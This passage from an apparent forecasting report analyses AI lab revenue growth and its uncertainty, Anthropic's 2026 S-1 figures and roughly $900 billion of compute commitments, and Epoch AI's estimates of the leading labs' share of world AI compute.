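| Constant 3x | $315 billion | $945 billion | $2.8 trillion |
| Factors of 3, 2 and 1.5 | $315 billion | $630 billion | $945 billion |
| Logarithmic rate halves each year | $232 billion | $345 billion | $420 billion |

The third result uses the ratio 1.10 / 0.69 = 1.585. After three years, 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup> is 0.875, and exp(1.585 × 0.875) is 4.0, so revenue quadruples. The ceiling on this path is $512 billion.

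"Halving each year" can describe two different forecasts. In the formula, the growth rate starts falling immediately, so revenue grows only 2.2x in the first year despite starting at a 3x pace. If the rate instead stayed at 3x for a full year and then dropped in yearly steps, revenue would grow 3x, 1.73x and 1.32x in successive years, reaching $718 billion. A forecaster has to specify whether 3x is the current pace or the total growth over the coming year.

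Converting revenue into a compute budget requires a ratio of compute spending to revenue. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the year. The two figures add up to about 0.7 times the companies' combined revenue run rate of $131 billion. At the same ratio, the August 2026 revenue corresponds to a compute budget of $74 billion.

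| Growth assumption | Compute budget in August 2029, per year | Growth in spending | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3x | $2.0 trillion | 27x | 59x |
| Factors of 3, 2 and 1.5 | $660 billion | 9x | 20x |
| Logarithmic rate halves each year | $290 billion | 4x | 9x |

The last column assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. The highest budget is almost seven times the lowest, although all three paths begin with the same revenue and growth rate. The multiple would have to change by a similar factor to affect the budget as much. If it fell from 0.7 to 0.35 on the constant path, the budget would still be $1 trillion, about equal to one estimate of the world's capital expenditure on AI and other computing in 2026.

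Assuming a fixed multiple also leaves out what happens when growth is slower than expected. Suppose that in August 2026 the labs had committed to enough compute for 3x growth over the following 18 months. Their compute bill would reach $382 billion a year in February 2028, but on the path where the growth rate halves, revenue would be only $293 billion a year by then. The multiple would rise to 1.3, and the labs would need to raise $89 billion a year from investors for compute alone. Slower growth would therefore make compute budgets harder to pay for before it reduced them.

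Labs and lenders commit money on this basis. In November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. At $53 of annual revenue per $100 invested, the project needed about $27 billion a year in revenue. Anthropic's run rate passed that within five months, though the same revenue also had to pay for all its other compute. A lender who expected growth to slow sharply in 2026 would probably have turned down a loan that now looks quite safe.

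Early data will not show which path the labs are on. Constant 3x growth from mid-August gives $132 billion by the end of October 2026, the halving path gives $130 billion, and the actual figure was $131 billion. Even in August 2027 the two paths differ by only 36%, while Epoch AI allows for an error of about 30% in each reported run rate. The first and second rows of the table give the same figures until the second year, and by then the labs will have had to order much of the capacity they want for 2029.

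### What three yearly growth rates can establish

More careful statistics may not reduce the spread between these paths. The combined series has yearly growth factors of 3.1, 4.7 and 7.5. A standard method for predicting the next factor treats the logarithms of these three as independent draws from the same normal distribution.

The logarithms are 1.13, 1.55 and 2.01. Their average is 1.56, which corresponds to growth of 4.8x, and their standard deviation is 0.44. A 95% prediction interval for the next value is

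average ± *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of observations. The 1/*n* allows for error in the average, and *t* allows for error in the standard deviation. With three observations *t* is 4.30, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample. The calculation is

1.56 ± 4.30 × 0.44 × 1.155 = 1.56 ± 2.20,

so the logarithmic rate lies between −0.63 and 3.76. In ordinary growth factors, that is 0.5x to 43x.

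Starting from $105 billion, this range runs from $56 billion to $4.5 trillion after one year, which covers both a collapse of the industry and its growth beyond the size of most national economies. On these assumptions, the yearly data alone support nothing narrower, though no forecaster believes in a range this wide. An 80% interval is also wide, from 1.8x to 12x.

A forecaster can narrow the interval by changing the assumptions, without adding any information. On a logarithmic scale, the three factors lie almost exactly on a rising straight line. If the forecaster assumes that this line continues, the best estimate for next year is 12x and the 95% interval shrinks to between 7x and 19x. That interval allows only a slight slowdown, from 7.5x to about 7x, but the combined pace dropped to about 3x a year soon afterwards. Three points can easily fall close to a line by chance, and the third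 factor covers less than eight months.

### Why monthly figures add less than they seem to

Epoch AI's growth estimates for the individual companies are far more precise; the range for OpenAI is 3.3x to 3.6x. These estimates are based on many run rates a year instead of one, and constant exponentials fit those run rates very well. The fit for OpenAI has an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.99, so a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in the logarithm of its revenue.

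A high *R*<sup>2</sup> is weak evidence of constant growth when revenue has risen many times over. If a company's revenue grows 3x, then 2x, then 1.5x in successive years, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its four annual run rates still has an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.96. The overall rise is so large that the slowdown accounts for little of the variation.

The narrow range for OpenAI also depends on the assumption that each report deviates from the trend independently, which is not true of monthly revenue. If a new model brings in an unexpected 20% more revenue in March and the customers stay, the figures for April and every later month are 20% higher too. A fitted line treats each of these figures as separate evidence of faster growth, although they all reflect the same one-time increase.

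The companies' methods can make neighbouring revenue figures more dependent on each other. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage based on recent data. If the projection is too optimistic, several reports in a row may share the error. Companies also choose when to publish a run rate, and they have more reason to do so after a good month. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither lab's method would survive an audit by a major accounting firm.

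If surprises in revenue are permanent, the months in between add nothing to the estimate of average growth. The logarithmic growth over a year is the sum of twelve monthly changes:

(ln *R*<sub>1</sub> − ln *R*<sub>0</sub>) + (ln *R*<sub>2</sub> − ln *R*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (ln *R*<sub>12</sub> − ln *R*<sub>11</sub>) = ln *R*<sub>12</sub> − ln *R*<sub>0</sub>.

Average log growth depends only on the first and last run rates, because the figures between them cancel. Three years of data therefore give the same average whether a forecaster has 4 yearly run rates or 37 monthly ones. With yearly scatter of 0.44, the standard error of that average is 0.44/√3 = 0.25. A 95% interval for long-run growth then runs from about 2.9x to 7.9x, and only a longer history would narrow it.

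OpenAI and Anthropic both grew at rates outside Epoch AI's narrow ranges. From the beginning of 2026 to the end of November, OpenAI grew at about 2.7x a year, below its range of 3.3x to 3.6x. Anthropic went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, or 14x a year, above its range of 8x to 12x. Epoch AI wrote that its intervals reflected noise in the data and were not full forecasts, so these results do not contradict it. Anyone who used the intervals as forecasts would have been far too confident about both companies.

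### Information that narrows the range

Monthly figures do help measure how much growth varies. A forecaster who knew the yearly scatter was 0.44, instead of estimating it from three values, could replace 4.30 with 1.96 in the prediction formula, which would shrink the interval from 0.5x–43x to 1.8x–13x. Monthly data can provide part of that knowledge, but good and bad months tend to come in runs. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the spring of 2026, doubled in about four months and then went flat again. Treating months as independent would understate how much whole years can differ.

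The growth of other companies helps in judging how plausible the top of the range is. Few have doubled their revenue in a year from above $1 billion, and 13x growth from $105 billion would have no precedent. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already grown faster than that history would suggest for several years in a row, so the history should lower the odds of very fast growth without ruling it out.

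Physical capacity sets a firmer limit on revenue. At about $13.5 billion of revenue per gigawatt, roughly Anthropic's ratio in autumn 2026, the $4.5 trillion at the top of the original interval would require more than 330 gigawatts of data centres. That is about two-thirds of American electricity production, and no one could build that much capacity in a year. Higher prices could raise revenue per gigawatt, but not by enough to make a forecast of 43x plausible.

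Knowing how customers pay helps set the bottom of the range, because revenue from annual contracts is safer than revenue from developers who buy tokens by the day and can switch to a cheaper model at any time. Product data also help separate growth due to diffusion from growth due to new capabilities. If existing customers buy more after a new model appears, better models are adding to sales. If growth comes mainly from new customers signing up for the same product, it should slow as fewer potential customers remain. Landymore reports that insiders attributed OpenAI's flat autumn to customers not increasing their spending.

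More accurate accounts would reduce errors in measuring growth over short periods. With a 30% error in each run rate, measured growth of 3x over one year is consistent with anything from about 2x to 4.6x. Over three years, the same errors put average yearly growth between 2.6x and 3.5x, a narrower range because the errors are small relative to a 27-fold increase. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and will have to publish quarterly results, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Audited figures will let forecasters detect a slowdown sooner, perhaps within two or three quarters, but forecasters will still have to judge whether it is permanent or another pause like Anthropic's in late 2025.

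## Anthropic in 2026: a noisy revenue series and $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic published detailed accounts on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. Amendments on November 2 and November 10 added its third-quarter results and latest run rate. Forecasters can now check most of a year of run rates against recognised revenue and compare both with the computing capacity Anthropic has promised to pay for.

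### Where the run rates come from

| Date | Run rate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | company announcement |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | company announcement, with a funding round |
| Early April | above $30 billion | company announcement |
| Late May | $47 billion | company announcement, with a funding round |
| End of July | above $65 billion | press report |
| September 30 | about $71 billion | filing, by subtraction |
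| October 31 | about $81 billion | filing |

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* traces the February and May figures to the two funding rounds. The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which cites one unnamed person. Only the last two figures come from the filing. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) puts the September 30 figure at $71 billion and reports that Anthropic gave the October figure as $10 billion higher.

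Revenue figures from nearby dates do not always agree. *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, from The Next Web, put Anthropic past $50 billion on June 1, days after the company announced $47 billion. Press errors can be much larger. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Financial Times cut its figure for OpenAI's run rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion and blamed a miscalculation. The Nasdaq share index fell 1.25% on the news.

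### Checking the run rates against the accounts

Anthropic's amended filing gives quarterly revenue to the nearest million dollars. The first-quarter figures below are first-half totals minus second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute cost | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about 2.3x | about $3.4 billion | 71% | −$1.7 billion |
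| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 2.4x | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 1.5x | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Annualized third-quarter revenue, $67.8 billion, was below the September 30 run rate because the quarter also includes July, when sales were lower. A run rate based on the last 28 days reflects sales about two weeks before its date. Moving each run rate back two weeks and assuming smooth growth between them gives third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, within 1% of the actual amount, so the figure from Reuters' unnamed source was probably about right.

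The same check would expose a badly wrong run rate. For example, if Anthropic had reached a $100 billion run rate by the end of September, its third-quarter revenue would have been more than $20 billion. A forecaster who sees a surprisingly high run rate in the press can wait for the quarterly accounts, or at least work out what revenue it implies.

Dina reported that investors at an October 14 meeting heard a revenue figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter. Wheatley noted at the time that nobody had said whether this was before or after the cloud platforms' cut. The accounts, which record cloud sales before that cut, show revenue within 1% of that figure.

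The net loss is much less useful for judging what Anthropic can spend. It was $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but Ehsan reports that $21.9 billion of this was a non-cash charge, mostly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares.

### How the window changes the trend

To annualise growth over a period of *m* months, a forecaster calculates

yearly growth factor = (final run rate / initial run rate)<sup>12/*m*</sup>.

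The choice of period matters enormously for Anthropic. The last column multiplies October's $81 billion by each growth factor.

| Period | Growth in the period | Growth per year | Implied run rate in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to early April | 3.3x | 93x | $7.5 trillion |
| Early April to late May | 1.6x | 25x | $2.0 trillion |
| Late May to end of July | 1.4x | 6.4x | $510 billion |
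| August and September | 1.09x | 1.7x | $140 billion |
| October | 1.14x | 4.9x | $390 billion |
| All ten months | 9x | 14x | $1.1 trillion |

The highest forecast is more than 50 times the lowest, although every row uses revenue from the same company and year. InterCapital, an investment firm, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter. Growth that fast would have brought the run rate to $720 billion. Amodei was almost certainly giving an annualised figure, since tripling every quarter comes to 3<sup>4</sup> = 81x a year.

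Rounding also matters over a period as short as a month. If Anthropic rounds both its run rate and the monthly increase to the nearest billion dollars, October's growth could be anywhere from 4.4x to 5.4x a year.

Holidays can distort the figures more. The 28 days ending on September 30 contain 20 weekdays, and one of them is Labor Day, when many American offices close. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage. If these customers used nothing on Labor Day, the September run rate was about 4% too low. Correcting for this would raise it to $74 billion and reduce October's growth from 4.9x a year to 3x. The real effect is smaller, because many customers are abroad and some software runs on holidays.

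The starting figure for the year has the same problem, since the last 28 days of December include Christmas. If Anthropic calculated its $9 billion the same way, normal sales were somewhat higher and first-quarter growth was somewhat slower than they appear. The run rate for December 31, 2026 could also look weak even if Anthropic loses no customers.

Measuring over ten months smooths out holidays and rounding, but the result, 14x, mostly reflects growth before June. Anthropic grew at 3.6x a year from late May to the end of October, a period that includes both the weak late summer and the October rebound. Recognised revenue grew at 4.6x a year between the second and third quarters. Both rates are better starting points for a forecast than 14x or 1.7x, and Anthropic expects its growth rate "to decline over time".

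*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) derives two very different forecasts from the accounts. Applying any of the growth rates measured in the filing gives revenue of at least $193 billion for the next year. The other forecast assumes that the third quarter's slowdown continues. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, about a third of its previous rate. If it keeps falling in the same proportion, to 15%, then 5%, and so on, revenue over the next four quarters adds up to only about $82 billion.

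The lower forecast already looks too pessimistic. Cape Fear Advisors published it before Anthropic announced October's run rate of $81 billion, which was almost as high as the forecast for the whole year. The forecast would be right only if revenue almost stopped growing after October.

### What slowed growth in the third quarter

Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI, several Anthropic models that users disliked, and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model. It also mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer, and predicts that growth will pick up in the fourth quarter. October's figure supports that prediction so far.

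Anthropic also lowered its prices. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown, though they may have prevented a larger loss of customers.

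Most of the growth over the past year came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so its customers from a year earlier were paying roughly nine times as much, while total revenue grew about twelvefold. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900, but many of these were probably smaller customers who had increased their spending.

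Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models released in the previous six months. Together with the growth in existing accounts, this suggests that revenue is growing partly because the models are getting better, not just because AI is spreading to new customers. But customers tend to switch to each new model when it appears, so they might have spent much of the same money on the older ones. The 80% figure is stronger evidence that Anthropic could lose much of its revenue within months if a competitor's next model were clearly better.

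### The capacity shortage

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei spoke about the risks of ordering too much or too little compute before demand is known. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

A company that plans this way should expect to run short of compute most of the time, because there is a 90% chance that demand will exceed the plan. That happened in 2026, when Anthropic's run rate by the end of October was 2.5 times the highest figure it had expected for December.

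At first Anthropic earned more from each dollar of compute. Revenue grew 2.4x in the second quarter, while compute costs grew about 1.7x. Anthropic also began renting chips that were already running. After its May agreement with xAI for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, it signed further deals with SpaceX, which now owns those sites. The deals give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Spread evenly over three and a half years, the payments would be up to $34 billion a year, not far below what Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

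The shortage then raised Anthropic's costs. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, more than the $4.3 billion increase in its total compute costs from the second quarter. Anthropic named this spending as one of two main reasons for its operating loss, along with a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 give a rough idea of the extra cost. Renting an H100 cost $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract signed in October 2025 and $2.75 at the short-term rate in September 2026. If Anthropic's prices differed by the same proportion, the compute it bought for $5.0 billion would have cost $3.1 billion under contracts signed a year earlier. That $1.9 billion difference is more than three times Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter. Anthropic uses many kinds of chips, so the true premium could be much larger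 or smaller.

The same prices suggest how cautious a lab should be. A lab that orders a chip in advance pays $1.70 an hour whether or not it needs the chip. A lab that waits pays $2.75, but only if it needs it. Ordering in advance is cheaper on average if

probability of needing the chip > $1.70 / $2.75 = 62%.

On price alone, a lab should therefore order enough capacity for the 38th percentile of demand. Anthropic's 10th percentile means ordering only chips that it has at least a 90% chance of needing. That would minimise its expected costs only if short-term compute were 11% more expensive than compute ordered in advance.

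The calculation leaves out the risk of bankruptcy from unused capacity, which favours ordering less, and the risk of finding no chips to rent, which favours ordering more. A lab signing contracts in 2025 also could not know short-term rents for 2026. Rents had been falling for two years, so waiting looked cheaper than it turned out to be.

### Who receives the $900.9 billion

Anthropic has since committed to far more capacity. Its purchase commitments and leases totalled $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment and $900.9 billion eight days later.

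| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion |
| All other commitments | about $504 billion |

The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums that Anthropic owes even if it does not use the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). But Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so if a data centre opens late, the payments start late.

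Leases make up much of the remainder. By June 30, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power agreements last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. In a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners secure sites and power for data centres dedicated to the company. The programme includes five-year leases with $125.2 billion of rent. Anthropic expects this capacity to replace some of its expensive short-term compute.

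News reports in late October gave several lower totals. Forlini's highest figure was $567 billion, Kahn's $750 billion, and Mowshowitz's about $800 billion. Kahn's total includes chip leases and $475 billion of cloud contracts, and the other differences probably also depend on which leases each writer counted. A forecaster comparing labs should first check whether each total includes leases, because cloud contracts alone would leave out almost half of what Anthropic has promised to pay.

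### When the payments fall due

About half of the commitments fall after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

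Commitments through 2030 total $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year. That annual figure is 2.7 times Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the third quarter and more than its October revenue run rate, so the company cannot pay for the commitments from current revenue.

How fast revenue has to grow depends on how much of it Anthropic can spend on compute. If revenue starts at *R*<sub>0</sub> a year and grows by a constant factor *g*, the total over *T* years is

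total revenue = *R*<sub>0</sub> × (*g*<sup>*T*</sup> − 1) / ln *g*.

The commitments run from September 30, 2026, when *R*<sub>0</sub> was $71 billion, and the end of 2030 is 4.25 years after that date. If compute takes half of revenue, Anthropic needs $451.6 billion / 0.5 = $903 billion of revenue over that period, so its revenue must grow 1.56x a year. The table repeats the calculation for other multiples and for the first twelve months alone.

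| Compute spending divided by revenue | Revenue needed in the first 12 months | Growth needed in that year | Yearly growth needed through 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $141 billion | 3.5x | 1.56x |
| 0.6 | $118 billion | 2.6x | 1.46x |
| 1.0 | $71 billion | none | 1.2x |

The growth needed through 2030 is modest by Anthropic's standards, and lower than the 1.77x a year in OpenAI's July plan. The first year is much more demanding, because Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 3.5x to keep compute at half of revenue, as it was in the second quarter. That is almost exactly its average pace since late May. Compute would be 86% of revenue at Cape Fear Advisors' lower forecast of $82 billion, and 37% at $193 billion.

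The requirement falls in later years partly because Anthropic has not yet signed all of its contracts for those years. If it keeps expanding, its 2029 compute budget will be well above what it has committed to so far, and it will need more revenue to cover it.

### If revenue stopped growing

Anthropic would have trouble reducing these payments if demand weakened, while Kahn reports that much of its revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes for compute over the next twelve months. Anthropic has begun to offer lower prices to companies that agree to multi-year minimums, which would reduce the mismatch between its commitments and those of its customers.

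It also has a great deal of cash. On September 30 it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line, and its share sale was expected to raise up to $64.4 billion. Suppose its run rate stays at $81 billion until the end of 2030. Costs other than compute were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, leaving out stock-based pay and the donation charge. If these also stay level, the account through 2030 is:

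- revenue of $344 billion;
- committed compute payments of $452 billion;
- other costs of $78 billion;
- a shortfall of $186 billion.

The cash, credit line and share sale add up to $211 billion, so Anthropic could just about pay its bills through 2030 without any growth. This fits Amodei's description of planning for a weak outcome. But if the run rate dropped by a third, to $54 billion, the shortfall would be about $300 billion, more than these sources would cover. Anthropic would also have to repay anything it drew on the credit line, and it would have little chance of raising more money from investors after several years of stagnation.

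### Contracts as a lower bound on the compute budget

Multiplying Anthropic's current revenue by its current multiple would underestimate its next compute budget. At October's run rate and the third-quarter multiple of 0.58, it would spend $47 billion a year on compute, but its contracts already require it to spend $70.7 billion over the twelve months to September 2027. A forecast based on revenue would reach that amount only by assuming substantial growth.

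The final bill could be higher, because Anthropic may rent more capacity at short notice, as it did in 2026. If its compute spending keeps growing 4x a year, the rate Josh You estimated, it will total about $100 billion over those twelve months. Existing contracts cover about 70% of that. Construction delays could push some of the $70.7 billion into later years, but the contracts are still a better guide to 2027 spending than any growth rate from Anthropic's 2026 revenue.

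## Epoch AI's estimate of the labs' share of world compute: a ceiling on growth

Anthropic's contracts show how much capacity it has promised to pay for, but its suppliers can deliver only the chips that factories produce and other buyers don't take. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's AI compute the leading labs were using. He found that they had plenty of room to grow at the end of 2025, but that OpenAI and Anthropic could use up most of that room within about five years.

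### Estimating each lab's compute

OpenAI was the easiest lab to estimate because it had disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Josh You assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation. Epoch AI illustrates the method with a year in which Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000. The H100s account for 60% of the power, so a lab that adds 100 megawatts gets 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each kind. For OpenAI, the method gave about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 900 per megawatt.

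The main doubt is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other overheads. If it covers both, the true number of chips could be up to 30% lower than the estimate. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance.

The other labs required more guesswork, and Epoch AI published more detailed estimates in September. For Anthropic, it started from OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts and used a median of 1,377 megawatts in its model. It assumed that 52% of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest powered Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977:

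1,377 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The chip mix matters less than one might expect. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

For xAI, now called SpaceXAI, Epoch AI could count the chips at two sites in Memphis. Google and Meta own their chips but use many of them outside their AI labs. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which roughly 3.4 million were running. Google has said about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that Google DeepMind's work took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which is 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million H100e. For Meta, Epoch AI assumed that the AI lab used about half of the company's 1.7 million running H100e, plus a small amount of rented compute.

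The table shows Epoch AI's September estimates for the end of 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100e, the total running worldwide if installation takes three months.

| Lab | H100e | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
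| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | – | 38% |

### Chips sold and chips running

The shares depend on how many of the world's chips were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered, before they are installed, and does not subtract retired ones. By that count, the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If installation takes six months rather than three, only 12 million of them were running, because sales were growing so fast that 40% of all the computing power ever sold had been sold in the previous six months.

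Josh You concluded that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's running AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The September estimates for the two labs combined are slightly higher, at 18% with a three-month delay and 24% with a six-month delay.

He also thought the five labs together probably used less than half. With a six-month delay, dividing their 6.1 million H100e by 12 million gives 51%, but fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips would be running too. Allowing for that lowers the labs' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%. His claim therefore holds under either delay, though only narrowly under the longer one.

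Most of the world's compute belongs to companies that rent it out or use it in other products. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little but were among the largest customers, so ownership figures understate how much compute they used.

The labs' shares have probably risen since then. If OpenAI and Anthropic each increase their computing power 4x in 2026, they will together have 11.7 million H100e by the end of the year. If world compute grows 2.5x to 3x, that would be 24–29% of the running total, assuming a three-month delay. SpaceXAI's position is more complicated, because its parent company now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic but has expanded Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, the most of any known data centre. By that estimate,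 Aschenbrenner's forecast of a million-H100e cluster in 2026 has come true.

### When the room runs out

If a group of labs starts with a share *s*<sub>0</sub> of world compute, its share after *t* years is

share = *s*<sub>0</sub> × (labs' growth factor / world growth factor)<sup>*t*</sup>.

In Josh You's example, two labs start with 20% of world compute. Their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles after ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years, which he rounds to 2.5, and reaches 84% after five years. He calls this a naive illustration. The result is sensitive to both growth rates.

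| Labs' growth | World growth | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3x | 2.5x | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The second row may be closer to current trends than the first. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from 6x in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5x, growth in the total stock will slow to that rate. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

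Two labs are unlikely to reach 80% of world compute, because their rivals want the same chips. If all five labs grow 4x a year from their combined 38%, they would need all of it after 3.4 years, even if world compute grows 3x a year. Much of the remaining compute is also committed under long contracts, so the labs would have to pay its current users to give it up. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows this is possible.

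Dean's forecast for AI 2027, in which the largest two or three companies each have 15–20% of world compute by the end of 2027, leaves some room for their shares to grow. A lab that later reaches half of world compute can double its share only once more, and after that its compute can grow no faster than the world's.

### What faster world growth would cost

For the labs to keep growing at 4x a year after that point, world supply would have to grow at 4x too. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, spending would have to grow

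4 / 1.3 = 3.1x a year.

*Trends in AI* reports a 49% annual improvement since 2023, and at that rate spending would still have to grow 2.7x. Josh You put the world's AI capital expenditure at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and said the largest technology companies had been increasing theirs by about 70% a year.

| World AI capital expenditure | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
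| Growing 1.7x a year | $1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Growing 3.1x a year | $1 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion |

The second path would take about 8% of today's world output by 2029. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the labs' computing power has to grow more slowly.

Capital expenditure in 2026 has kept up with the 70% trend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, compared with about $250 billion in 2024, which is growth of about 70% a year. Some of the money pays for future capacity and for maintaining existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so not all of it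 adds computing power right away.

The four companies' forecasts imply that they will spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, not because it lacked money.

Financing could limit growth later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the capital expenditure of these four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth of 70% a year would then depend increasingly on borrowing. But Epoch AI concluded in its case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, since lenders had been willing to fund data centres before the revenue arrived.

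The world's stock of computing power would keep growing even if spending on it stayed level. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, so two-thirds of it is new, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. With level spending, the stock would grow 1.9x in the next year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. Ignoring retired chips, it would more than quadruple over the three years, compared with 27-fold growth if it kept tripling every year.

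### Reconciling the bottom-up and top-down estimates

A forecaster can estimate a lab's compute bottom-up, from its revenue and funding, or top-down, from its share of world supply. The bottom-up estimate can be more chips than will exist, and the top-down estimate can be more than the lab has money to rent. The forecaster can guard against both errors by making the two estimates separately and using the smaller one.

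A simple top-down estimate of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute at the end of 2027 starts with the 16 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it would reach 100 million by the end of 2027. If the two labs' share rises from 20% to 36%, as it does in the first two years of Josh You's example, they would have 36 million.

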